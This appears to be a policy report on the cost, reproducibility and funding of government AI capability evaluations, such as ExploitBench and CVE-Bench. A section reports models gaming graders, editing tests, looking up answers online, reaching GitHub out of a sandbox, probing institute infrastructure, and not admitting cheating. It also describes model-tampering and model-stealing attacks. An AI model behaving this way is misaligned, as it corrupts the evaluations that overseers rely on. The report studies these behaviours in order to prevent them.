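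In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) studied methods meant to remove dangerous knowledge from open-weight models. They were able to undo state-of-the-art methods within 16 steps of retraining. Attacks that changed a model's internals also gave a cautious estimate of how well new prompt-based attacks would work. A black-box test could have passed a model whose dangerous knowledge was still easy to recover.

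Developers have two main objections, security and intellectual property, and there is evidence for both. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) recovered an entire layer from each of two older OpenAI models for under $20, using information that OpenAI's public interface exposed. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. When OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model from users in 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason. Full weights are even more sensitive, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy and a university network is probably easier to break into than a leading developer's.

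These objections are strongest against handing over weights. A developer can let outsiders retrain a model or examine its internals through a restricted interface, or on its own premises, without giving them a copy. Even the US government's early access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. A university would have to accept similar conditions, and some would be awkward for a group that depends on students and open publication.

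How much access a group needs depends on what it wants to measure. ExploitBench grades the files an agent submits, so seeing inside the model would add little, but switching off the filters could change the result completely. Retraining access is much easier to justify for a test of whether a developer has really removed a dangerous ability. A group that asks for one specific kind of access, and explains which measurement would fail without it, gives the developer less reason to refuse than one that asks for the weights.

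## What a tool costs and who pays for it

A group with access to a model still has to pay to use it, as well as for experts, computers, storage, and repairs to the tool after publication. Few groups publish these costs. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) cites an audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi that found almost no disclosure of usage costs in well-known papers on agent benchmarks. Lee and Brumley did disclose usage costs for ExploitBench, so outsiders can estimate what it cost to run, though not what it cost to build.

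### Expert time

Writing for Bugcrowd, Brumley says that learning to turn a crash in V8 into full control typically takes years of specialised training. At the $10,000 that Google offers for a working attack, commissioning one for each of the 41 tasks would cost $410,000. He and Lee avoided this expense because their grader tests what a submitted file does, so it needs no reference attack for comparison. They instead had to write the software for *ExploitBench*, which took about 2,600 lines of code for the server inside each container and 1,300 for the program that runs the agents, plus the grading code inside V8.

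The CVE-Bench team wrote a working attack for every task. If an hour of a security researcher's time costs $100 with overheads, the 200 to 960 hours of work come to $20,000 to $96,000 before anyone has tested a model.

AI can now do some of this work cheaply. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that search for information and write professional reports, used Claude Opus 4.8 to generate its questions and scoring criteria. The 144 published cases cost $1,610.61 in model usage, or about $11 each. But the project first built material for five times as many cases, which would have cost about $8,000 at the same rate. Neither figure includes the cost of the people who designed the process. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) gives AI agents three hours and $200 to build an evaluation themselves. Even if agents become good at this, a government user would probably still want a specialist to check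 the tasks and the grader.

### The usage bill for ExploitBench

Testing one model in one condition takes 41 × 3 = 123 runs. The totals below are 123 times the mean cost per run, rounded to the nearest dollar.

| Model | Mean cost per run, main condition | 123 runs, main condition | 123 runs with coaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | $203.93 | $25,083 | $36,727 |
| GPT-5.5 | $51.40 | $6,322 | $8,224 |
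| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $35.45 | $4,360 | $6,472 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $29.56 | $3,636 | $5,631 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $28.04 | $3,449 | $2,462 |
| GLM 5.1 | $6.49 | $798 | $894 |
| Kimi K2.6 | $5.41 | $665 | $889 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $0.81 | $100 | $338 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | $0.77 | $95 | $200 |
| All nine | | $44,509 | $61,838 |

GPT-5.5's runs in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, add about $1,200, bringing the total to roughly $108,000. Coaching made most models more expensive to run because it kept them working longer. Gemini became cheaper, probably because its connection failed more often and ended runs early.

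These totals are reconstructed from mean costs, not invoices, and they exclude labour. More than half of the $108,000 is for Mythos Preview, and the *ExploitBench* website describes the Mythos costs as estimates rather than billed rates. As a partial check, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives a leaderboard total of $36,428 for 122 coached Mythos runs, which matches the mean in the paper. Its total for GPT-5.5 in Codex is $3,075, about two and a half times the figure the paper implies, but the difference barely affects the overall total.

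Actual usage was probably higher, because the totals leave out the two extra runs per task for Anthropic's models. If those runs cost the same on average as the runs counted, they would add about $55,000, for a total of about $162,000.

The bill could also have been much larger without caching. An agent sends its whole history back to the model at every turn, and many providers charge less for text they have recently processed and stored. About 99% of this text qualified for reuse when Lee and Brumley connected directly to the developers, but none did when they used a service that routes requests between providers. The direct connection halved the cost without changing the scores, so a group should check that caching works in a small pilot before the main experiment.

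A test also costs more when the model achieves more. According to the ExploitBench website, the cheapest combination of model and task that triggered a flaw averaged $0.32 per run, and the cheapest that gained control of memory inside V8's sandbox averaged $5. Mythos's complete attacks typically cost about $220. A group that budgets from a pilot with weak models will therefore underestimate the cost of testing the strongest model, which is usually the one a government most wants to know about.

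### How a budget shapes the result

Running each task once instead of three times would have cut the bill for Mythos in the main condition from $25,000 to about $8,400. But Mythos typically succeeded in two of three runs on the 18 tasks it completed, so a single run of each would probably have shown about 12 complete attacks, leading readers to underestimate the model.

Fewer runs also widen the error bars. Suppose a benchmark has n tasks, drawn at random from a larger set, and a group runs each one k times. The standard error of the average score is

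√((B + W/k) / n),

where B is the variance between tasks in the model's chance of success, and W is the variance between runs of the same task. Take an invented benchmark with 41 tasks, an average score of 50%, B = 0.09 and W = 0.16. One run per task gives a 95% margin of about 15 percentage points either way, and three runs reduce it to 12. A group that instead wrote 41 more tasks and ran all 82 once would get a margin of 11 points for two-thirds of the usage cost of three runs. More tasks are therefore the better purchase when they are cheap to write, as they are for ExploitBench, where a script builds each new environment. When every task needs days of expert work, repeat runs are probably better value.

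Leaving out expensive models saves more money but can remove the main finding. Without Mythos, the main condition would have cost about $19,400 and produced no complete attacks.

Narayanan and his colleagues faced similar choices with a smaller budget, about $40,000, for Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). They paid an average of $1.84 per run, compared with about $46 for ExploitBench. Even without Mythos, ExploitBench cost about $22 per run, because its agents can work for up to 300 turns on a hard problem. The HAL researchers chose breadth over repetition, running most evaluations only once, without the repeat trials needed to estimate uncertainty. They also left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, because they expected it to cost about $20,000, and tested the cheaper Sonnet 4 instead.

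Such gaps make models harder to compare. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses a later, larger set of HAL's results, in which only nine of the 54 models appear on every benchmark. It attributes the missing combinations of model and benchmark to the high cost of agent evaluations.

Changing the scaffold can save more money than any cut in the number of runs. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold cost $171 and Claude Sonnet 4 with another cost $1,577, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. That comparison changes both the model and the scaffold, so the ExploitBench runs, which compare scaffolds on the same model, are better evidence. GPT-5.5 cost about a fifth as much per run in Codex as in the plain scaffold, and it reached Tier 3 on 20 tasks instead of 13. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a $22,000 study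 that found a 33-fold spread in cost on identical tasks, depending on how the agent was configured. But a group that picks the cheapest scaffold for each model can no longer tell how much of a score is due to the model.

Another way to save money is to stop runs that look likely to fail. *EarlyEval* (2026) predicts an agent's success partway through a task and ends the run early, which left the rankings largely unchanged on three benchmarks of everyday software and tool use. Stopping early looks riskier in tests of dangerous capabilities. On the tasks where Mythos completed an attack, it usually did so between turns 110 and 200, long after its early progress. A predictor trained on weaker models' runs, which almost never ended in a completed attack, might have stopped it too soon.

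Groups should also set aside money for runs they will have to discard. Narayanan and his colleagues found only after an expensive set of runs that one scaffold contained examples from the benchmark, and they had to exclude its results. Spending limits can also cause delays. In 2025, Anthropic's default limit was $5,000 a month even for its highest tier of customers, a fifth of what it cost to run Mythos in ExploitBench's main condition.

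### Computing and storage

When a developer hosts the model, the group needs computers only for the test environments. Storage for ExploitBench is a modest expense, since one four-terabyte drive would hold all 41 containers. Running many containers at once takes far more equipment, because agents rebuild V8 and the grader uses a lot of memory. The HAL researchers had to write software to manage their rented virtual machines.

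Computing adds more to the cost when the agent has to train models or run scientific software. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests whether agents can do AI research, estimates over $300 in model usage for a full pass and another $360 for a graphics processor. Some scientific benchmarks involve no paid model. Hugging Face reports that testing one new design on The Well, a collection of physics simulations, takes about 960 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, that is $2,400.

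### Sources of money outside government

**AI developers** can pay in credits or by running the tests themselves. Anthropic's four models account for about $82,000 of ExploitBench's reconstructed cost of $108,000. Cheng and colleagues write that Anthropic ran these models itself, so the company seems to have supplied much of the project's computing directly. The Decoder reports that OpenAI also gave credits. If the two companies covered all use of their own models, the academics needed only about $9,500 for the other four developers' models. Neither the paper nor The Decoder gives the value of the credits.

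Smaller awards pay for little testing. OpenAI's access programme gives at most $1,000 in credits, enough for 19 runs of GPT-5.5 in ExploitBench's main condition or about 100 in Codex. A group cannot use credits to pay salaries or another company's bills, and they leave it dependent on a company whose models it is grading.

**Philanthropic grants** are more flexible because they can pay staff. HAL had money from the grant-makers Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, as well as credits from OpenAI, but its paper does not give the amounts. One of the few published sums is the $50,000 that private donors gave to keep Inspect Evals going. That would have covered one run of ExploitBench's main condition, with nothing left for labour.

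**Prizes** reward finished work. CVE-Bench was among the winners of SafeBench, a competition for safety benchmarks. A prize can help fund repairs or the next project, but a group has to find the money for experts and model usage before it knows whether it will win, so prizes favour groups that already have funding.

**Universities** help pay for tools through salaries, student stipends and internal programmes. Two Princeton programmes, the Princeton AI Lab and the Princeton Language and Intelligence Initiative, helped fund HAL. Internal money is probably most useful at the start, when a group needs a working prototype to show a foundation, a developer or a government agency that gives research grants.

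**Public computing schemes**, mainly the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) in the United States and the AI Research Resource in Britain, give researchers time on shared machines. They suit groups that want to run or retrain open-weight models, or whose tests need many graphics processors. They would have done little to reduce ExploitBench's $108,000 usage bill. GLM 5.1 and Kimi K2.6, which a university could host itself, account for only about $3,200 of it, and the expensive models run only on computers their developers control or approve. Shared supercomputers also often restrict the container software that such tests use, so a group should check before it applies for time.

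### Upkeep after publication

Upkeep is the hardest cost to fund because it has no natural end and produces little that a researcher can publish. A grant application can describe a new benchmark, its authors and a completion date, but it can't list future repairs because nobody knows which tasks will prove faulty or which developers will change their interfaces.

Even a respected benchmark can need substantial repair. *CVE-Bench v2.0*, by Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, reports that CVE-Bench's developers ran pilot experiments after its release and found two serious faults in the grading. One goal open to agents was to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The grader checked only whether something had contacted the server, so agents passed by contacting it themselves. The repair affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

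The other fault was in grading attacks that make a database pause and use the delay to extract information. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so agents could pass with a command that the database never carried out. The new version requires agents to obtain actual data, which affected nine of the 40 tasks and cut success rates by up to 32.5%. The team also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success. The people best placed to find these faults had already published their paper, and a government that relied on the first version would have overestimated what the agents could do.

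Repairing a test adds the cost of running models on it again, because the old scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Generality Labs has packaged *ExploitBench* for Inspect using a second, hardened release of the containers, and warns that even the package's closest settings do not exactly reproduce the original. Retesting all nine models in the main condition would cost another $44,500 at the original prices. By default, the package runs each task once, which makes it affordable for more users but makes the scores less certain.

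Keeping a leaderboard current costs money even if nothing breaks. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of HAL's benchmarks at roughly $800.

ExploitBench is far more expensive. Running it on four new models a year, each costing as much as GPT-5.5, would cost about $25,000 in usage alone. That is more than the eight public models cost in the original main condition.

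In October 2025, HAL's researchers planned to keep adding models and benchmarks for two years. They have since announced on Princeton University's *HAL* website that they have paused adding new models. They also report correcting some grading errors on one benchmark by hand, then declaring the benchmark solved. Money may not be the reason for the pause. The project had already automated most of the routine work. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before HAL, and its software cut that to hours. But someone still had to notice that a provider had swapped the model behind an unchanged name, or that OpenAI had withdrawn a setting that many scaffolds relied on.

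A group can make upkeep easier to fund by including its cost in the original funding application. That cost would cover part of a named engineer's time, testing a fixed number of new models each year, and one complete rerun after a major repair. For a test like ExploitBench, the rerun could cost as much as the first main experiment.

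## Reproducing scores and keeping a public test valid

Few groups have the resources to retest every model after a benchmark is repaired, so most users compare a new score with an older one that somebody else produced. The comparison is fair only if both testers measured the same thing and neither model got around the test. Open publication helps meet the first condition by letting outsiders see what the testers did, but it makes the second harder to meet.

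### Reruns, re-implementations and new tests

Rerunning a test with the same code, environment and settings can reveal that a score depended on luck, or that somebody installed the model incorrectly. CAISI made a similar check on DeepSeek V4 Pro by reproducing the developer's score on GPQA Diamond. Results from agent tests are seldom as easy to reproduce, because an agent makes different choices each time. In *ExploitBench*, a model that gained control of memory inside V8's sandbox at least once on a task typically did so in only 60% to 80% of its runs on that task.

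A re-implementation keeps the tasks but runs them in new software. If the scores agree, they probably don't depend on a quirk of the original code. A disagreement is hard to explain, because a rewrite usually changes several things at once. UK AISI's *CVEBench*, for example, is an Inspect version of the Illinois benchmark CVE-Bench. It branched from a saved version of the original code, which has since changed. By default it runs on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, where it supports only some of the 40 tasks. CAISI's internal version uses a third selection of tasks. Three scores labelled "CVE-Bench" could therefore come from three sets of tasks, marked by graders with different faults.

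A result can also be checked with a new test that measures the same skill using different tasks. CAISI and UK AISI did this with GLM-5.2, and both judged its cyber skills similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. Such agreement is better evidence than a successful rerun of one test, since two unrelated sets of tasks are unlikely to share a flaw, but the comparison is less precise. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, whereas CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind across five domains. Both institutes found that V4 Pro trails, and their estimates of the gap may not conflict, because they measured different skills.

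### GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench

CAISI's report of 8 July 2026 gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. The joint assessment that UK AISI and CAISI published on 23 July gives 24%, which The Decoder quotes more precisely as 24.4%. The institutes do not mention the earlier score in the joint assessment or explain the difference.

Chance is one possible cause. CAISI reports a standard error of 0.9 points for the first score. If the second has a similar error and the two are independent, chance would produce a gap of three points or more about once in 50 comparisons. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but only if 0.9 is the right error to use. CAISI does not describe the calculation. All four standard errors that it gives for ExploitBench match the formula

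√(p(1 − p) / 1,968),

where p is the model's score and 1,968 is 41 tasks × 16 steps × 3 runs. This suggests that CAISI ran each task three times and treated every step as a separate coin toss. The steps are far from independent, though. An agent that can't trigger a flaw can't use it to read memory, so one lucky run may add several steps at once. Other steps hardly vary at all, because a model completes them in nearly every run or never. The true variation between two runs of the whole benchmark could be larger or smaller than the formula implies.

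The settings may also have changed. CAISI's first score comes from its own version of Inspect with AutoNudge on, and the joint assessment doesn't specify whether the institutes used that feature again. It also omits the number of runs and the treatment of runs that broke down. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether the three-point difference comes from chance, the settings or the way the institutes hosted the model.

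CAISI's scores differ more from those on the benchmark's public leaderboard. The table compares CAISI's scores with the leaderboard scores The Decoder reported for coached runs, converted from steps out of 16 to percentages.

| Model | Leaderboard, with coaching | CAISI, AutoNudge on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 61.9% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.4% | 40.7% |

Mythos scored about five points lower in CAISI's version and GPT-5.5 about six points higher, which cut the gap between them from 27.4 points to 16.5. CAISI switched off OpenAI's system-level safeguards, which may have helped GPT-5.5. The scoring rule could explain the lower figure for Mythos. The leaderboard counts a complete attack as all 16 steps, even if the agent skipped some. CAISI reports the percentage of steps that the model achieved, so an agent would lose marks for skipped steps if CAISI doesn't apply the same rule. This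 would hardly affect GLM-5.2, which scored below 25% and so can have completed few attacks, if any.

Scores also depend on the rules for failed runs. Generality Labs' Inspect version of *ExploitBench* has two settings for runs in which the agent never submits anything for grading. The recommended setting reports an error, while the other, which imitates the original software, records a zero. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 runs and averages 40% on the rest. Its score is 32% if the refusals count as zeros and 40% if the tester leaves them out. Both figures are defensible, but only the first reflects how often the model refuses.

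Developers sometimes mix such figures in one table. *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai's page for its newer model, lists GLM-5.3 at 54.4% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 at 24.4%. The figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the joint assessment to the decimal, so Z.ai probably copied them. Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 itself, in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold, and credited the model with every step it reached in any of three runs. This rule raises scores considerably. A model with an even chance of completing a step in each run averages 50% on that step, but has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of completing it at least once in three runs. GLM-5.3 may well be much better at writing exploits than its predecessor, but the 30-point difference doesn't measure the improvement. Readers can work this out only because Z.ai published its settings in a footnote.

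### CAISI's lower scores on SWE-bench Verified

CAISI warns that its SWE-bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators'. It thinks the likely reasons are differences in the system prompt, scaffold and token budget. It has not reported an experiment that varies these one at a time, so their relative importance is unknown.

CAISI sets a budget of 500,000 "weighted tokens" per task, half of what it allows on CTF-Archive and PortBench. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and each token sent to it, including the history that the agent resends at every turn, adds another 0.02. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens, reads 300,000 new ones and receives ten million in total uses 100,000 + 69,000 + 200,000 = 369,000 weighted tokens. More than half comes from the resent history. The rule therefore limits long runs more tightly than a cap on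 written tokens would, and a model that needs many attempts to repair a program could run out.

CAISI uses the same budget and scaffold for every model, so its scores can be compared with one another. A developer has reason to choose the prompt, scaffold and budget that suit its own model, which gives a better estimate of the most the model can do. A gap between CAISI's score and the developer's is therefore not by itself evidence that either made a mistake.

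The set of tasks has also changed slightly. CAISI used 498 tasks in the logs it analysed in November 2025 and 489 in July 2026. If the only change was that it dropped nine tasks, a score near 75% could shift by at most about 1.5 percentage points.

### CAISI's search for cheating

Cheating can raise a score even when everybody uses the same settings. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (November 2025), Hamin and Edelman describe a search of CAISI's past transcripts for cheating. They say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that undermines the measurement. They distinguish solution contamination, where the model gets information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, where it exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to earn marks without doing the intended task.

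CAISI searched the transcripts with an AI-based tool, and people checked every successful case it reported. The tool may have missed others, so the percentages are minimums.

| Benchmark | What models did | Form of cheating | Runs passed by cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags and walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up newer versions of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
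| SWE-bench Verified | Removed checks or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

Unlike training on the answers, solution contamination happens during the test, so it can affect a benchmark that is newer than the model. On Cybench, GPT-5 downloaded a write-up of a puzzle, searched it for text in the flag format and submitted what it found. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI's o3 looked up the repaired code on GitHub, or installed the latest version of the library and read the source. Agents can also find answers in the test environment without internet access. CAISI discovered that it had accidentally left one Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could reach.

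The clearest example of grader gaming comes from CVE-Bench. GPT-4o was supposed to send a request written to trap a server in an endless loop. Instead, it flooded the server with random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server was down, so it passed the attempt.

The cheating rates for Cybench and SWE-bench Verified are too low to change most conclusions about an average model, but some models cheated more than others. OpenAI's o4-mini accounted for all five cases of fitting code to the tests, or 1% of its 498 runs. The problem is more serious on CVE-Bench, where if a model passed 20% of its runs and 4.8 percentage points of that came from cheating, almost a quarter of its successes would be false. But CAISI searched only 15 CVE-Bench tasks, and several models exploited the same few loopholes, so repairing the affected tasks would probably remove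 much of the problem.

Attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. Every model that CAISI checked for flag-guessing did it in at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, some models edited the tests used to grade their work, but CAISI restores those files before grading. This takes little effort and protects the score whether or not a model has changed the tests.

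UK AISI later counted attempts to cheat in its own cyber tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Comparing these rates with CAISI's percentages can't show that cheating has grown, because CAISI counted only successful cheating. UK AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to try to cheat more often. The institute reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has inflated them.

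Asking the model is a poor substitute for that review. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), models described their attempts as wrong less than half the time, and often did not mention cheating in their written reasoning. The institute also reports that, on a task its staff had accidentally made impossible, the model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the institute's infrastructure, which set off a security alert. Builders therefore have both safety and scientific reasons to confirm that each task has a solution.

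### Kimi K3 and a benchmark's published answers

Public benchmarks often keep their answers in the same online repository as their code. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a test in which the American start-up Frontier Security gave Kimi K3 defensive security tasks. The model found it could connect to GitHub, copied the benchmark's official repository and searched the files for solutions. Frontier Security had not meant to give it internet access, but the network settings allowed some outgoing traffic.

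Frontier Security had built its environment with Inspect and described the opening as a leak in the sandbox. UK AISI rejected that account as "inaccurate and irresponsible" and said users must configure the software for their own needs. On the facts Ticong reports, UK AISI has the better case about who was responsible, although software for testing hacking ability should probably block internet access by default. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, also suggested that Kimi K3 lacks the internal restraints of other models. The incident is weak evidence for that, since o3 and GPT-5 had already looked up answers in CAISI's tests.

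Cutting off the internet would have prevented this, but some agents need to download software to do their work, which is why CAISI had allowed access during SWE-bench Verified. A common compromise is to permit only certain sites. For its ExploitBench runs, Z.ai permitted only essential ones, such as the main Python and Debian package repositories. That suits a test of attacks on a browser engine, but on SWE-bench Verified an agent could still use the Python repository to download repaired versions of the libraries it has to fix. A tester could prevent this by installing the necessary packages in advance and then disconnecting the container.

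Checks for cheating can also reject legitimate work. Z.ai removed automatic checks from two other benchmarks for this reason and used AI models to inspect the solutions instead. This probably reduced false alarms, but it meant that Z.ai, the developer, decided which of its own model's successes counted.

### DeepSeek V4 and the choice of benchmarks

Training data are a harder problem than live internet access because testers usually can't see what a model has learned from. People who argue for secret tests often cite results like CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

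Contamination is one explanation. DeepSeek's training data may have contained public test questions, or the company may have tuned the model for well-known benchmarks. Two of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's main comparison used non-public tasks: PortBench and the "semi-private" part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. V4 Pro did poorly on both. But some of CAISI's other results suggest contamination is less important.

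| Benchmark | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Public | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| PortBench | Private | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Semi-private | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, although that benchmark's puzzles come from a public website. On the two software benchmarks, V4 Pro and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini score almost the same, and both score about 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-bench Verified. If that drop proved contamination, it would count against OpenAI as much as DeepSeek. A simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and separates strong models from weaker ones, which SWE-bench Verified no longer does very well.

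DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks could also account for much of the difference, since a company has an interest in featuring tests on which its model does well. CAISI fixed its suite before seeing the results, but the chart it compares with DeepSeek's selection shows only the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 Pro lagged. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks in the full suite (FrontierScience and the three mathematics sets). The eight-month estimate is fairer than the chart because it draws on 16 benchmarks.

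Settings are a third possible cause. CAISI reproduced the GPQA score, so a faulty installation is unlikely. But GPQA is a set of multiple-choice questions, so that result is little evidence of how well V4 Pro works in CAISI's agent scaffold. DeepSeek might have got higher scores on PortBench or CTF-Archive with its own scaffold.

The evidence supports CAISI's view that DeepSeek's selection made the model look stronger than it is. It doesn't establish how much of the gap comes from leaked questions, and V4 Pro may simply be better at mathematics and science than at long tasks with tools. The same question applies to CAISI's results for GLM-5.2. Z.ai placed that model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it trailed Opus 4.6 by 42% to 60% on PortBench and by only about four points on SWE-bench Verified.

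### Open and held-out tasks

Publishing a test lets others find its faults, but it also reveals the answers. Secrecy therefore appeals to governments, and the European Commission wants private tools from its suppliers. Academics find secrecy awkward because a benchmark that nobody can inspect is hard to publish and rarely cited.

Keeping a benchmark private also doesn't fix a bad grader. CAISI found the highest rate of successful cheating on its internal CVE-Bench, which is partly private. The fixes CAISI planned to adopt came from the public version, and without it CAISI might have had to find them itself.

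One compromise is to publish half of the tasks and hold back the rest. This gives outsiders real examples to inspect and practise on, and a model that does much better on the public half may have seen the answers. This comparison is weak for small benchmarks. With 50 tasks in each half and a true success rate of 50% on both, the two scores could differ by 20 points through chance. The halves must also be equally difficult. Comparing several models helps to check this, because a harder private half should lower every model's score, while contamination should affect some models more than others.

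Private tasks are no longer completely private once a group tests a closed model on them. ARC-AGI-2's middle set is called "semi-private" because a limited number of outside parties may have seen its tasks. A group can slow the leakage by testing closed models on its private tasks only occasionally.

A test that regularly adds new tasks does not need to keep them secret indefinitely. LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, collects new problems from online contests and records when each one appeared, according to LLM Stats. A tester can then use only problems published after a model's training data ends. This works well where someone else steadily produces new problems with reliable answers. The difficulty may change from month to month, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. OpenAI faced this uncertainty when it tested GPT-6 Astra on newer V8 flaws.

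The last option is to publish the method and keep the tasks private. CAISI has not released PortBench's tasks, but it has explained what the benchmark measures and how it scores a model, and it plans to release a detailed description. With enough detail, another group could write its own tasks and check whether models rank in the same order. This takes more work than rerunning the original test but is more convincing, because leaks of the original tasks would not affect scores on the new ones.

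For most academic groups that supply governments, a public benchmark with a smaller private set is probably the best choice. Reviewers and other researchers can examine the design, the government can check for contamination, and the group needs to protect only a few dozen tasks. ExploitBench's script would make such a private set fairly easy to produce. For a test of biological weapons knowledge, a group may be able to safely publish only the method.

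### What to publish with a tool

Hamin and Edelman recommend that evaluators review transcripts, close loopholes, give models clear rules and agree on what agents may do in each benchmark. The dataset *ExploitBench results*, which a user shares on Hugging Face, offers a practical model for the records. It lists the versions of the benchmark, scaffold and containers for every result, along with the settings, random seeds, dates, costs and failures. With those examples and the discrepancies above in mind, a group should publish:

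- the exact version of the tasks, grader and containers behind each score, and a note with every repair that explains which older scores are no longer comparable;
- the scoring rule as a formula, including the number of runs, whether the score is an average or a best result, and how refusals and broken runs count;
- the model's full identifier, the date, the prompt, the scaffold, the budget and the state of the developer's filters;
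- what the agent may do, especially whether it may use the internet or download packages, and which actions count as cheating;
- the transcripts, or, where these are too dangerous to release, the number of suspicious runs and how the group looked for them;
- separate scores for public and private tasks;
- scores for each task from one open-weight model, with the exact weights and settings, so that a new user can check an installation before testing anything else.

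## How the UK and US institutes work with universities

If a group publishes its tasks, code and settings, a government can run the test without asking. UK AISI and CAISI both use tests published this way, which requires only staff time. They also pay outsiders for research and testing, although much of the money for evaluation tools goes to companies and non-profits. Universities can get more from a formal arrangement than from releasing code, but each type of arrangement has its own conditions.

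### Routes into the two institutes

| Route | How it works | What the group receives | What the group owes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal uptake | The institute copies code the group has already published | Nothing, unless the institute sends back repairs | Nothing |
| Research grant | The institute funds a project the group has proposed | Salaries and research costs, up to a limit | The research and progress reports, but no guaranteed product |
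| Service contract | The institute buys a specified piece of work | An agreed price | That work, by a deadline |
| Bounty | The institute invites tools and pays for those it accepts | A reward, often after much of the work is done | A tool that meets the institute's criteria |
| Cooperative agreement | A US agency funds a project and takes a substantial part in it | Research costs and the help of agency staff | The research, planned jointly with the agency |
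| Joint research agreement | Each side pays for its own share of the work | Staff time, data or equipment | Its own staff time and anything else it promised |

In the United States, the usual joint research agreement is a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. Unlike the similarly named "cooperative agreement", a CRADA does not allow the agency to pay its partner.

The best-documented academic tools seem to have reached the institutes informally. It is unclear whether Arizona State University agreed to CAISI's use of its puzzles in CTF-Archive-Diamond or received anything for them. ETH Zurich's group benefited from the government's use of AgentDojo, because the government's repairs and extra tasks were added to the original. Informal adoption is also the only route for a group unknown to the government.

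It is harder to tell how universities worked with CAISI on its private benchmarks. In its announcement of the DeepSeek results, NIST described the benchmarks as "built by CAISI in partnership with academic institutions and other federal agencies". That could mean paid contracts, unpaid CRADAs or a few professors giving advice. NIST presents CAISI as the builder and the universities as helpers, so the universities probably could not publish or sell the benchmarks on their own.

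### UK AISI's budget and grants

According to ABC News, CAISI's $10 million a year is about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, which puts the British figure at roughly $80 million. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for UK AISI in October, more than a year's budget at the current level, but did not give the period the money covers. With roughly 100 employees, UK AISI can build many tools itself, and it still has money to spend on outside work.

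Grants are the easiest way for universities to work with the AI Security Institute. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* records an October 2024 call for research on systemic safety, which concerns AI's effects on wider society and infrastructure. Academics, companies and civil society groups could each apply for up to £200,000, and the institute announced 20 awards in April 2025. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reports that a later Challenge Fund had £5 million for work on AI misuse and the protection of critical systems, also with a limit of £200,000 per project. At that limit, the fund could support 25 projects.

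The Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend, is larger. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) announced the first 60 projects and put total funding at £27 million, or at most £450,000 per project on average. The total includes contributions from partners. AISI puts its grant funding at more than £15 million.

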